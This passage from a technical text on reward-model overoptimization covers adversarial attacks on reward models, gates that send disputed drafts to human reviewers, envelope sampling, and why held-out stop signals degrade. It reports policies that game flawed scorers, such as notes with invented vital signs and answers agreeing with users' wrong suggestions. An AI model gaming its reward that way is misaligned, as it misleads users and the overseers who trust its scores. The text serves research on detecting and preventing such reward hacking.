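| Reward model | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B | Weakness found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma 27B | 100 | 99 | 99 | Responses that repeat the prompt |
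| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83 | 71 | 24 | Gibberish in the middle of a long text |
| Nemotron 340B | 79 | 76 | 82 | Text without punctuation |

The attacks seldom worked on reward models other than their target, which is expected because the method searches for errors that only one model makes.

After retraining on adversarial pairs, 8-billion-parameter reward models trained on human preferences let policies keep improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as a conventional reward model did. In the simulated setting, the best quality reached was only slightly higher, so the main benefit is that stopping late does less damage. Using more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the resulting policies worse, perhaps because the pairs were too alike. The whole process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

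The experiments also show when disagreement is a useful trigger. Among ordinary responses, the disagreement measure had a correlation of only −0.05 with true quality, which fits Gleave and Irving's finding that choosing disputed comparisons did not save labels. Among adversarial responses, the correlation was −0.70. Part of this difference follows from the setup, because the adversarial policy searches for responses with a low R₂ score and R₂ is itself a fair guide to quality. Still, the evidence better supports a gate that reacts only to extreme disagreement than one that reacts to any disagreement.

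Adv-RM fails when both reward models overrate the same bad response, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. It can also teach R₁ something false when the two disagree and R₂ is wrong. In 17% of the attacks on Llama-Nemotron 70B, human judges didn't prefer the ordinary response to the adversarial one. If adversarial training pairs had the same error rate, about one label in six would be unjustified. Having people check a sample of the pairs before retraining would take little work.

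### Falling back or asking someone

When two reward models score different responses highest on a high-stakes prompt, a developer can choose a response without using either model. The simplest way is to sample one response from the reference policy and use it. In reinforcement learning, the equivalent is to give every response to that prompt the same reward, so that only the KL penalty applies. Training on other prompts can still change the policy's response to this one, because the policy uses the same weights for all prompts.

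Falling back to the reference policy often loses more quality than it saves. In the bell-curve example, it would give up the best-of-16 winner's entire 1.58-point improvement in quality to avoid a much smaller loss from picking the wrong winner. Falling back makes sense when the reference policy is known to be safe and a rare error would do serious harm, as with the dangerous dose in the three-response example.

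The alternative is to ask a better judge. Xu, Lu and colleagues tested this in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025), using a reward model that compares two responses directly and estimates how unlike its training data the pair is. If that estimate exceeded a threshold, DeepSeek-R1, a slower reasoning model, judged the pair instead. They chose not to defer a pair just because it was a close call, since a better judge may not be able to settle it. The table gives percent accuracy on RewardBench.

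| Share of pairs deferred | Most uncertain pairs | Same number of random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.3 | 87.3 |
| 9.2% | 89.2 | 87.5 |
| 24.1% | 90.6 | 88.2 |
| 42.5% | 91.6 | 89.1 |
| 100% | 92.3 | 92.3 |

Deferring the most uncertain 9.2% of pairs helped more than deferring a random 24.1%. The benefit was larger on RM-Bench, a test in which style can mislead a reward model, but more errors also remained. Deferring the most uncertain 44% of pairs raised accuracy from 68.0% to 81.9%, while deferring all pairs raised it to 88.1%. The reward model was therefore wrong on many pairs that the gate did not defer.

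The evidence from reinforcement learning is weaker. Deferring the most uncertain 18% of pairs raised the policy's win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended answers, from 28.1% to 29.8%. But deferring a random 6% lowered it to 26.5%, a change about as large as the gain and hard to explain except as noise between runs. Xu and colleagues suggest sending the most uncertain pairs to human annotators but don't test it.

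#### A gate with numbers

Suppose a service drafts answers to 10,000 high-stakes health questions a week, and a qualified person can check a draft before it goes out. For each question, reward model A picks the best of 16 drafts, and reward model B scores the same drafts. All figures in this example are illustrative.

A's pick contains a serious error on 500 questions. B picks a different draft on 4,000 questions, including 300 of those 500. On the other 200, both models pick the same bad draft. The gate triggers based on B's score gap, which is how much higher B scores its own pick than A's. When triggered, it shows both drafts to a reviewer, who spends four minutes on them at a cost of $4.

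| B's gap must be at least | Questions deferred | Weekly cost | Errors sent to a reviewer | Errors missed below the threshold | Errors missed because both agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 500 (5%) | $2,000 | 140 | 160 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 1,500 (15%) | $6,000 | 240 | 60 | 200 |
| Any difference | 4,000 (40%) | $16,000 | 300 | 0 | 200 |

At a threshold of 1.0, the gate costs about $14 for each error it sends to a reviewer. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 sends 100 more errors at $40 each, and removing it sends another 60 at $167 each. If the service would pay $100 to avoid a serious error, 0.5 is the best of the three options. If reviewers catch 90% of the errors they see, 284 of the original 500 still reach users at a threshold of 0.5, including 200 on which the reward models agree.

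No threshold catches those 200 errors, so the service should also review a random sample of the 6,000 questions on which the models agree. Reviewing 300 would cost $1,200. If the error rate is 3.3%, the sample would contain about ten errors and estimate the rate with a standard error of about one percentage point. The true rate could be much higher. Kohli found a 9.1% error rate among unanimous judges, which would mean about 546 errors in the 6,000 questions.

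The reviewing budget also depends on n, because reward models pick different winners more often as n grows. This gate works for products where a draft can wait for review. A chatbot has to answer at once, so its developer can use human decisions only to improve later training.

### Which responses people should label

People can also label responses before optimization starts. In that case, labelling ordinary responses from the reference policy is inefficient, because the responses that a reward model badly overrates may be very rare there. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, prove a bound that explains the problem. If a developer corrects a scorer using labelled responses and then optimizes a policy for it,

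loss of value ≤ (1/2λ) · coverage factor · variance of the remaining error.

The loss is relative to optimizing the true reward and includes the KL penalty. The remaining error is measured on the distribution the labelled responses came from. The coverage factor is large if an optimized policy might often give a response that this distribution rarely includes. In the three-response example at λ = 0.5, optimizing r₁ raises the probability of c from 1% to 88%, so labelling reference responses gives a coverage factor of at least 88.

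The paper's solution, envelope sampling, selects each response for labelling with a chance proportional to the highest probability any plausible optimized policy would give it. This minimizes the worst-case coverage factor. In practice, the developer first optimizes a policy for the uncorrected scorer, draws responses from it, and keeps the less likely ones more often. The method assumes that the true reward is fairly close to the scorer, but the paper acknowledges that a developer usually can't verify this.

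In one experiment, a small language model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The scorer rewarded complete documentation, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs. Dandapanthula and colleagues corrected the scorer's instructions using eight notes labelled by a stronger language model instead of physicians, then used the corrected scorer to train the small model. The share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8% when the eight notes came from the original model, but fell to 1.0% when they came from envelope sampling.

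A second experiment used trivia questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer and the scorer rewarded agreeing with the user. Collecting a label for every possible answer took about 450 draws with envelope sampling and more than 14,000 from the original model. This exaggerates the usual advantage of envelope sampling, because each label corrected only its own answer, whereas a real reward model would generalize to similar answers.

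Envelope sampling doesn't require reward models to disagree, so it can find errors they share. Bai and colleagues used an older method with the same advantage. They trained a policy, collected human comparisons of its responses, retrained the reward model on old and new data, and repeated the process. To keep the responses varied, they drew them from several versions of the policy at once. Each round requires new labels and a new training run, but the labels cover responses that optimization has produced.

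### Why a stop signal loses value with use

A held-out reward model is useful because nobody has optimized for its errors. This stops being true once developers repeatedly choose whatever it scores highly.

Suppose a developer tries 20 training runs with different settings and keeps the one that the held-out model scores highest. The model's average score for each run is the run's true quality plus an error, and both vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1. The chosen run will score about 0.26 points above the average run, and half of that lead will be error. Scoring more prompts won't reduce the error if it comes from a consistent bias, such as overrating bullet points, because the developer will have chosen a run that uses more of them.

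Tuning the settings in response to the score makes this worse. A developer who adjusts the training recipe each time the held-out score falls is selecting recipes that the held-out model scores highly. Afrin and Shihab's bound requires that model's errors to stay as small as before, and there is then little reason to expect that they will. Filtering training data with the held-out model, or adding it to the ensemble, has the same effect more directly. Adv-RM's second model, R₂, can't serve as the held-out model either, because the retrained R₁ has learned from R₂'s scores, so a developer who uses Adv-RM needs a third reward model as a stop signal.

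Developers can slow this loss by setting the trigger before the run, checking the score less often and recording every decision that depends on it. After many such decisions, they should replace the held-out model with one trained on new comparisons. They should also keep a final test that they never use for tuning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends held-out human judgments, adversarial prompts and safety tests for this purpose. Human judgments also lose value if developers keep tuning to the same prompts and annotators, so each final test needs new prompts.
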